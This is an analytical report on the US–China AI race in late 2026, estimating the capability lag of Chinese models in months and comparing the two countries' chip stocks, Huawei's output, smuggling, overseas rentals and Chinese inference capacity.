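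The same article reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis' separate cyber index, completing 57% of the tasks. This seems to contradict the government results, although the government tested a different model that was three months older. Test conditions may also matter, because the government testers switched off the system-level safeguards on American models. The public versions refuse some hacking tasks, so ranking them may understate what American models can do.

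There is little direct information about the chips that trained K3. Artificial Analysis' review lists the model's size, price and input formats but not its training hardware. The best clue is a report in The Business Times that Moonshot expects a delay if it loses its overseas compute, which suggests that the company relies heavily on chips in foreign data centres. If K3 was trained on such chips, it is evidence of what a Chinese company can do with rented American hardware, but not much evidence of what one could do with Huawei's.

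### Why points and months disagree

Bloomberg Intelligence tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models as a percentage. The gap averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. But in November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that the American lead was six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months.

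A small percentage can represent many months of work. To convert a gap in points into time, one divides it by the leader's rate of progress:

lag in months = gap in points / points the leader gains per month

The ECI frontier gains about 1.2 points a month. A model that scores 3% less than a leader at 160 is 4.8 points behind, or about four months. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same two models would be 8% apart, but the lag would still be about four months.

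The rate of progress isn't constant either. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight ECI points behind the best closed ones. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, that gap would be a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured four, which implies that the frontier had recently advanced faster.

Revising the tests can change the measured gap even when the models stay the same. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54 points on Artificial Analysis' index, six fewer than GPT-5.5 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). By July, Artificial Analysis had revised the index, and K2.6 scored 44 while GPT-5.5 scored about 57, a gap of roughly 13 points.

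Measures of the gap that spring varied even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and China Daily quotes its figure of 2.7% for March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in the year. CAISI found a lag of eight months for a model released in April.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why no choice of index fully solves this. Benchmark scores can usually tell us which of two models is better, but one extra point may be a trivial improvement at one place on the scale and a large one at another. Months are the safer unit, since a lag in months needs only the order of the models and their release dates. (A lag read off fitted trend lines loses this advantage, because the fit treats every point as equal.)

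### Looking back and looking ahead

The lags so far are all backward-looking, meaning they count the months since American models passed the level that Chinese models have now. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking lag, the time from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches it. The two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady pace, but they differ if the leader has just made a jump or the follower improves more slowly.

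K3 is a good example because Anthropic had just made such a jump. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, whose ECI scaling01 estimates at 161. K3 scored 5.5 points lower, so its backward-looking lag does not count Mythos Preview. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, so closing the gap would take about five months from July. scaling01's fitted trend has Moonshot reaching 161 on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview appeared. Z.ai's trend gives 8.8 months, and the combined trend of the best Chinese models gives 11.

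These are extrapolations from a handful of releases, and both K3's score and Mythos Preview's are scaling01's own estimates. Moonshot's 90% interval alone runs from 7 to 10.6 months. The extrapolations also assume that Chinese developers keep improving at their past rate. If the November rule takes chips away from them, the forward-looking lag will grow first, because the backward-looking lag still depends on models they trained before the rule.

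### What the tests miss

Public tests leave out models that American companies use internally. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its announcement. Counted from that date, Moonshot's forward-looking lag would be ten months. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back larger models in July, and adds that American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which may delay their releases by a month relative to Chinese ones. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, so the lag should be adjusted only by the difference between the two countries' delays.

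Developers can also tune their models to the tests they expect. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3, 24 measured vision or work by agents. None covered long documents or hacking, and few involved difficult mathematics. Most public tests use short, automatically graded tasks with clear instructions, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. Scores therefore overstate every model's ability, especially if its developer concentrated on such tasks. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese state research academy, told an interviewer that Chinese models were weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily.

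Yu also said Chinese models can have an advantage on Chinese-language tasks. The Artificial Analysis index is mostly in English, so for users in China the gap may be smaller than the index shows.

### The lag in late 2026

| Measure | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | Kimi K3 (July) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Kimi K3 (July) | 2.9 |
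| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 |
| ECI, nearest American models | Kimi K3 (July) | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | Kimi K3 (July) | 6.1 |
| CAISI, all tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | 6 |
| CAISI, all tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | 8 |
| ECI, forward-looking | Moonshot's trend to Mythos Preview | 8.6 |

A fair estimate for late 2026 is a lag of three to nine months, most likely five or six for general ability. The low end comes from the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3.1 Pro was three points behind in October. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily, also puts the gap at two to three months. The lags of under two months in the table are probably too short, because they were measured just after a major Chinese release, on tests that suit such models. Three weeks later, Opus 5 was six points ahead of K3.

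CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the forward-looking estimates and K3's weak mathematics results support the high end. The figure of five or six months has the broadest support, because the ECI estimate for K3 and CAISI's overall rating of GLM-5.2 both put the lag there, and different people ran different tests on different models. The low end has the newest evidence, K3.1 Pro's score from October, while the results behind the high end date from April to July.

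## Chip estimates: how much computing power each country can use

The chip gap between the United States and China is much wider than half a year of model progress would suggest. Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimated in December 2026 that the five American developers with the most compute averaged 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, while the top five in China averaged 130,000. The ratio is about ten to one, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The interval is wide because nobody can count these chips directly. Developers rarely publish their totals, smugglers hide theirs, and many of the chips that Chinese companies use are in other countries.

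### Adding up a country's chips

Most estimates start from supply. The analyst lists the ways a country's companies can get chips, estimates the number of each type, and converts them to a common unit:

usable compute = sum over chip types of (number of chips × performance relative to the unit)

China gets computing power from legal chip purchases, domestic production, smuggling and rental abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of it came from domestic chips and foreign cloud services. Epoch AI's total for the leading chip designers was 20 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk concluded that China had access to about an eighth of the world's compute.

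Chip counts can mislead unless they are converted to computing power. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China and Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, according to Blablová and Rahman. Most of the Nvidia chips were H20s, which are much slower than 910Bs.

The conversion depends on the number format, because AI chips work faster on numbers stored in fewer bits. At 8 bits, an H100 performs about 2 quadrillion operations a second (2 petaflops) and a B300 about 4.5, so a B300 counts as 2.3 H100s. The measure in the US export rules multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and uses the highest result. The B300 scores highest at 4 bits, with 13.5 petaflops, so it counts as 3.4 H100s on that measure. ChinaTalk's total is therefore 1.2 million B300-equivalents at 8 bits or 0.8 million on the export-rule measure. The first total is 50% higher, although both cover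 the same chips.

Analysts also have to decide when to stop counting old chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that companies have used each generation for frontier training for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Counting every chip sold since 2022 gives a fair measure of the stock for now, but the total will soon include chips that few companies would choose for a large training run. Chinese companies will probably keep their old chips longer because they can't easily replace them.

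A second method is to estimate how much people use Chinese AI services and calculate how many chips that demand would require. A different analyst did this in another ChinaTalk article with the same title and also got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, but their agreement is weak evidence because the demand-side figure depends on the assumption that chips do useful work only 20% of the time. At 40%, the same usage would require half as many chips, and at 10%, twice as many. The second analyst admits to a good deal of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

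A third method surveys data centres, which are harder to hide than chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and finds over 24 gigawatts of capacity. Earlier published estimates had differed by a factor of 15. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the capacity. The United States has 56 gigawatts, only 2.3 times as much as China, but this ratio is a poor guide to the two countries' AI computing power. Capacity in gigawatts includes ordinary servers and empty halls, and vacancy rates in China are high. Nvidia's newest chips also do far more computation per watt than the older and domestic chips common in China. Such surveys are more useful for finding out who uses a building or for setting an upper limit on the number of chips inside.

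### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will ship that year. The average Ascend has about 0.6 times the throughput of an Nvidia H100, and the average Nvidia chip sold in 2026 has 3.9 times. Huawei's 2026 output is therefore equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The share rises to 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals most favorable to Huawei.

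Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, reaches 1 petaflop at 8-bit precision, half as much as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend at 4-bit precision. The gap per dollar is smaller, about 3.4 times, if the B300 costs $40,000 and the Ascend costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. Huawei's less mature software widens the gap in practice. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

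Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many more chips into one fast network. Its next system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this across thousands of chips, so performance depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. The design could suit large mixture-of-experts models, whose parts exchange many tiny messages, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge this.

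Production depends on two main components, the logic die that does the arithmetic and the memory that feeds it. A single defect can ruin a die, so the share of good dies (the yield) falls exponentially with size:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, 18% of the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, would work, and 35% of the 400 mm² dies in the 950. This is probably why Huawei switched to smaller dies when it began to rely more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Many of the earlier dies had come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, partly through a shell company that evaded the controls.

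Even with poor yields, SMIC can probably make enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calculates that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the logic die. Epoch AI estimates what Huawei can build in 2026 from each source of memory:

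| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

About a third of the year's "domestic" chips contain foreign memory, and only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Chinese companies had stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the US restricted sales in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI's weakest estimate is the amount of smuggled memory. Epoch AI attributes unusually high revenue at two memory distributors to smuggling, divides that revenue by an assumed price per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

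Public forecasts of Huawei's output have been far too low. US officials said that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI now thinks that 800,000 was about right. The Council calculated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would still produce computing power equal to only 5%, 4% and then 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips improve so fast.

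Chinese companies use a great many Nvidia chips, so the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's isn't the ratio of compute between China and the United States. It is closer to what the ratio of new compute would be without those chips. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, an Institute for Progress brief (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if there were no exports and no smuggling. It estimated that this advantage would fall below four times if the US government allowed sales of the B30A, a chip with half the performance of a B300. Both figures describe one year's additions. The ratio of total stocks changes more slowly because it includes chips China bought earlier.

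### How many chips smugglers bring in

Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024. Nanos and colleagues found restricted Nvidia chips in China that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, which suggests a much larger trade. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, and a rack with 72 B300s draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 per chip. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would correspond to 800,000 to 1.2 million chips, or very roughly 500,000 to 800,000 B300-equivalents. These numbers would be somewhat lower if the power figure includes cooling.

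This is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese compute totals about 1.2 million B300-equivalents, including rented chips, with smuggled chips among the smaller parts. Smuggling may have grown a lot since then, or one of the two figures is wrong.

Trade records can show how restricted chips travel, but they rarely give a total. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace the chips. It describes purchases by Chinese universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips. That would buy 115,000 B300s at $40,000 each. But imports into a third country don't prove that the chips went on to China, and some may have stayed there in data centres that Chinese customers used remotely.

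Prices are another clue. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported in November that the black-market price of a B300 rack had surged to $2.8 million. Rising prices mean that demand is growing faster than supply, but they don't show whether smugglers are bringing in fewer chips or buyers want more.

### How much China rents abroad

Rented chips are the largest unknown. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to find upper and lower limits on how many China rents. For the upper limit, she started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, removing what the leading American laboratories used left 11 million, and further subtractions left about 9 million available to rent. For the lower limit, she added up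 the deals journalists had reported and got 670,000.

King thought that if the reports were accurate, the true figure was probably near the lower limit, and cited a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million. The upper limit covers the whole rental market, and Chinese companies can't have been its only customers. But the lower limit counts only the deals that became public.

Pilz and Khan also estimate the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad at 670,000, but in B300-equivalents. That is at least 1.5 million in King's unit, more than twice her lower limit, so the matching numbers are a coincidence. An earlier estimate, also 670,000, is for the compute China would have for inference in 2026. It counts compute by use, regardless of location, so it can't confirm either rental figure.

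Company filings don't always reveal such deals. The British cloud company Nscale rented more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway to a Singaporean company called Spring, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing didn't mention that ByteDance owns Spring, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). It would take some 300 deals of this size to reach 670,000. In August 2026, the US agency in charge of the controls was still trying to find out how much Chinese companies rented, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

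Surveys of data-centre buildings suggest that Chinese technology companies use a lot of computing power abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre space these companies lease abroad to double to nearly 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029, which implies about 2 gigawatts now. Their estimate excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the same companies rent from Western clouds. Two gigawatts could power about a million B300s, but outsiders don't know how much of the space holds AI chips.

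This supply is also the easiest to lose. Even before the November rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their overseas business non-Chinese, according to Downing.

### Why the ratios differ

Pilz and Khan's comparison of the leading developers is one of four ratios in their study:

| What is compared | US advantage |
|---|---|
| All chips, by the country where they are | 11 to 1 |
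| All chips, by the country of the user | 8.1 to 1 |
| Average of the top five developers, by throughput | about 10 to 1 |
| Average of the top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

The counts by location and by user differ because companies use compute across borders. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't add to the stock in China, but the company can still train a model on them. The count by user therefore better measures what Chinese companies can do today, while the count by location is closer to what they would have left if they lost access abroad.

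Chinese rentals can't fully explain why the ratio falls from 11 to 8.1. If the American total were the same in both counts, adding 670,000 B300-equivalents to the Chinese side would cause that drop only if China had 1.9 million at home and the United States had 20.6 million. If the world's stock reaches 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, as recent growth implies, it will equal 16 million to 23 million B300-equivalents. Even the high end would leave almost nothing for other countries, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) put the American share of advanced AI clusters at almost three-quarters in May 2025. American companies also use many chips abroad, so their total is probably larger in the count by user, and China's stock at home is probably smaller than 1.9 million.

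The US-to-China compute ratio is higher for the leading developers (10.5, the exact ratio of the two averages) than for the two countries (8.1) because American compute is more concentrated. The top five developers' share of national compute is 1.3 times as large in the United States as in China (10.5 / 8.1). China could close this part of the gap by pooling its chips.

The fourth ratio measures the same chips' memory bandwidth (the amount of data they can read per second) rather than their throughput (the number of operations they can perform per second). An Ascend 950DT has only 15% of a B300's throughput at 4 bits but half its bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second against 8. Nvidia's H20 also has low throughput but high bandwidth. Chinese companies have many such chips, so they are less far behind in bandwidth than in throughput.

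Bandwidth matters most when a model writes its answers. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can produce one token for every user it is serving with a single reading. Suppose a model has *P* parameters of one byte each, and each token takes two operations per parameter. For *B* users on a chip with bandwidth *W* and throughput *F*,

time to read = P / W

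time to calculate = 2 × P × B / F

The two are equal when *B* is F / 2W. For the Ascend 950DT at 8 bits, this happens at 125 users, and for the B300 at about 280. With fewer than 125 users per chip, both chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, and the B300 is only twice as fast. With more than 280, both are limited by arithmetic, and the B300 is 4.5 times as fast. (Real chips also have to read a stored record of each user's conversation, which makes bandwidth more important.)

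In a final training run, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once, so throughput is usually the limit and the ten-to-one ratio applies. The same is true of reading a long prompt, which is why Huawei could use slower memory in the 950PR, a chip meant for that stage. Writing answers depends more on memory bandwidth, so 6.2 to one is a better guide there. Reinforcement learning also involves generating a lot of text, so a laboratory that does much of it needs bandwidth for training too.

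### One company at a time

An average of only five companies can hide large differences between them. Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents, while Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, has 350,000 and DeepSeek has 35,000.

| Chinese developer | B300-equivalents | OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (ByteDance) | 350,000 | 5.1 |
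| Average of the top five | 130,000 | 14 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 | 51 |

Seed has more than half of the top five's combined 650,000, and the other four average about 75,000. The gap between Seed and American developers is therefore much smaller than the headline ratio implies. The average American developer in the study has 3.9 times as much compute as Seed, close to the 3.5-to-1 ratio that Parrack uses for leading laboratories.

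The effect on training depends on the size of the final run. If OpenAI spends 5% of its annual compute on that run, Seed could match it with 26% of its own. A company with the average compute of China's top five would need 69%, which would leave little for experiments. DeepSeek would need 2.6 times its annual compute, yet its V4 Pro was only eight months behind the frontier in CAISI's tests.

Most of the 1.8 million goes to other uses, where the multiples apply more directly. OpenAI has nearly three times as much compute as China's top five developers combined. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate from May 2026 that OpenAI had about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. If OpenAI and DeepSeek ran equally demanding models and used the same share of their compute to serve them, OpenAI could do about 50 times as much work for its users.

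### How far the estimates can be trusted

The main estimates are consistent if the gap grew in 2026. Applying Carnegie's estimate of a three-quarters US share to the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives the United States 15 million, or 5.4 times ChinaTalk's figure for China. Pilz and Khan put the ratio at 8.1 a year later. For the ratio to rise that much, the United States would have had to add roughly 12 times as much compute as China during the year, which is plausible given that Nvidia alone made 26 times as much as Huawei. But ChinaTalk's range for China allows any ratio from 3 to 8 at the end of 2025, so the gap may hardly have changed. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in the same month as Pilz and Khan's study, Rhodium Group expects a ratio of 6 or 7 in 2027 unless the controls become much stricter.

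Many of these sources start from Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, so they are not fully independent, and an error in those figures would affect several of them at once. Epoch AI also thanks Khan for feedback in its report on Huawei.

Several of the authors also have a position on the policy. Khan co-wrote the 2025 brief that warned against selling the B30A, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues in its article that the controls should stay. A supporter of the controls may like a large ratio because it suggests that they work, but someone who wants to tighten them has a reason to find a lot of smuggling and renting, which makes the ratio smaller. An author's position alone therefore doesn't tell a reader whether to adjust the ratio up or down. On the other side, Jensen Huang said as Nvidia's chief executive that China was "right behind us" while the company was trying to sell it more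 chips.

The estimate of compute rented abroad is the most uncertain. If Chinese companies had, say, 1.5 million B300-equivalents at home, renting twice the 670,000 that Pilz and Khan estimate would increase their total by about 30% and lower the ratio from 8.1 to a little over 6. Renting none would raise the ratio to almost 12.

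## Services in operation: shortages in China and Chinese models on American chips

If Chinese companies are as short of chips as these estimates suggest, they should have trouble meeting demand whenever one of their models becomes popular. This has happened repeatedly since early 2025, although they still process an enormous amount of text every day.

### Paused sign-ups and higher prices

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, new traffic caused two weeks of server problems. On 6 February the company stopped customers from adding money to their accounts for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It blamed a lack of server resources, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025).

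A year later, on 12 February 2026, Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% for new customers. The company said it had to accommodate a rapid rise in users, Li and Cash reported for Reuters. *GLM-5*, an article on the Hugging Face website about the model Z.ai released that week, describes the increase as a way to profit from high demand. Both explanations may be right, but a company with plenty of spare chips would have had less reason to deter new customers.

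Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best-documented case. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later, because 48 hours of demand had brought its chips close to their limit. It promised to reopen subscriptions in batches, according to AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). TechNode (2026) reported that Moonshot reserved all available compute for existing subscribers in the meantime. Moonshot also split its subscription into separate plans for general use and programming to spread the load more evenly, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out*.

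An analyst at the research firm Omdia, quoted by AsiaOne, agreed that Moonshot had too few chips for the surge but thought the main reason was probably that it hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be. New models often strain a company's servers, and K3 needs a lot of compute for each request.

That explanation is less convincing for the next launch, because Moonshot had by then had three months to prepare for heavy demand. On 26 October, Moonshot apologised for limiting how many requests customers could send after the release of K3.1 Pro, and for using up their quotas needlessly. It gave subscribers back 25% of their monthly quota, about a week's use, according to Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026). But part of the trouble was that K3.1 Pro was badly tuned. It had been handing too many tasks to helper agents and writing overly long answers,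 and Moonshot changed its settings to reduce both.

American companies also limit usage. In March 2025, OpenAI restricted image generation because demand was overloading its chips, and Anthropic caps the use of its best models even for people who pay $200 a month. A usage limit alone therefore does not show that export controls caused a shortage. But the companies run short of computing capacity at very different scales. OpenAI serves around a billion people, while Moonshot had to turn away customers in the first week of a new product.

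### Hundreds of trillions of tokens a day

The volume of text that Chinese services process seems hard to reconcile with a shortage. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled roughly 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion in March 2026. By June the total had passed 500 trillion (TechNode, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*, 2026). ByteDance said its Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June, 1,500 times as many as in May 2024 (李, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*, 2026).

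虎嗅's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets these numbers beside the American ones:

| What the figure covers | Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| All of China | June 2026 | 500 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 trillion |
| Google, all products | May 2026 | 107 trillion |
| Google, API only | second quarter of 2026 | 32 trillion |
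| OpenAI, API only | April 2026 | 22 trillion |

Google's total for all its products is more than three times its API figure. ByteDance's figure probably also covers its own apps, so at best it can be compared with Google's total. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published an equivalent figure.

The national total also has problems. At the beginning of April, ByteDance reported 120 trillion tokens a day, which would have left only 20 trillion of the national 140 trillion for every other company in China. In June the remainder was 320 trillion. A change in how the national figure is counted seems much more likely than 16-fold growth in one quarter by all the other companies combined, unless ByteDance and the national statisticians never counted the same things.

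Tokens also differ greatly in how much compute they need. China's 500 trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second. A model that uses 20 billion parameters for each token needs about 40 billion operations per token. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that chips typically reach only about 10% of their top speed when generating text, which for an H100 is 200 trillion operations a second. At that rate, generating all of China's tokens would take 1.2 million H100s. With 100 billion active parameters it would take 5.8 million, twice as many as ChinaTalk estimated China had for all purposes. Most Chinese tokens must therefore either come from fairly small models or be input, which chips process more efficiently than they generate output.

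Agents raise token counts because they repeatedly reread the same material as they work. TechNode reported that Tencent's Hunyuan 3 received 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor had, but this does not mean that Tencent had 68 times as many chips.

ByteDance's revenue suggests that many of these tokens are cheap. Its model business was earning about $4 billion a year at the end of July, according to 虎嗅, while OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion and Anthropic about $65 billion. At 180 trillion tokens a day, ByteDance's revenue comes to 6 cents per million tokens. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, and Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). ByteDance gives much of its service away. More than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day, but the app earned less than a million yuan a day (about $140,000) in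 the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026).

Low prices are weak evidence that chips are plentiful. In February, Z.ai charged $3.20 per million output tokens for GLM-5, about an eighth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Smaller or more efficient models cost less to run, and if a model's parameters are public, other hosts can undercut a developer that charges much more than the running cost. Some Chinese companies also accept heavy losses. Between July and September 2026, Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost 10.5 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), three times the loss of a year earlier, on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan. Alibaba blamed spending on AI development and the rising inference costs of its Qwen app (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). In the same quarter, its revenue from AI-related products more than doubled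 from a year earlier to 17.9 billion yuan, so it had compute to sell.

Money, as well as chips, constrains Chinese AI companies. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A Chinese start-up that can't serve all its users might lack permission to buy better chips, the money to buy them, or both.

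The best evidence of Chinese inference capacity comes from a test by Z.ai in August. It offered its new GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, and ran all the traffic on Chinese chips. The model processed over 23 trillion tokens in less than a week, 虎嗅 reports, or more than 3 trillion a day. That is about 15% of the volume OpenAI reported for its API in April. OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, put the capacity available for testing at 100 trillion a day, but the traffic on OpenRouter used only a few per cent of that. (The model's 20% share of OpenRouter's traffic says little about its share of the world market. OpenRouter carried only 1–2% of the world's tokens in early 2026 and attracts users of open models, according to TBPN Digest (2026).)

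In 2025, Somala predicted that China would be well placed for inference. China could still buy the H20, which was better than the H100 at some inference work, and Chinese developers had made their models very cheap to run. Somala calculated that with a fifteenth of the American hardware and models 30 times as efficient, China could run twice as much inference as the United States. The growth in tokens supports part of this prediction, since chips that are poor for training can evidently serve small models to hundreds of millions of people. The thirtyfold advantage was unlikely to last, because American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods. Moonshot ran out of capacity within days of offering a very large model.

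### What Chinese developers say about their compute

At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American compute might be 10 to 100 times Chinese compute. He said that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026, partial translation). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

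Lin's remark about delivery matters more than the ratio because it implies that the shortage is worse for research compute than for compute overall. Suppose a company has a tenth of OpenAI's compute and uses 80% of it to serve customers. That leaves 2% of OpenAI's total for research. OpenAI uses about half of its compute for research, so it has about 25 times as much research compute as the company, but only ten times as much in total.

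Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, warned at the same event that "our gap might still be widening". Chinese companies had been releasing impressive open models, but American companies kept most of their best work closed, so outsiders could not see how far ahead they were. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could lead the world in three to five years, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Yao named chip production and software as bottlenecks but thought the bigger problem was that too few people in China took risks on unproven ideas.

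Later accounts describe companies that have adapted to the shortage. According to Gordon, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and therefore concentrated on research and efficiency. At a Shanghai conference in July, developers told Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin concluded that scarcity was now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Part of the burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that domestic computing power was developing faster than expected, though he also expected the new American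 rule to slow the growth of Alibaba's cloud business.

These people know which projects their companies have postponed for lack of chips, which outsiders can't learn from chip sales. But none of them published a chip count, and Lin's range is so wide that it hardly tests the estimates. It fits OpenAI's estimated leads over DeepSeek and the average top-five Chinese developer, but not the smaller one over ByteDance's Seed. Lin also didn't say how much of the shortage came from export controls and how much from Alibaba's own budget.

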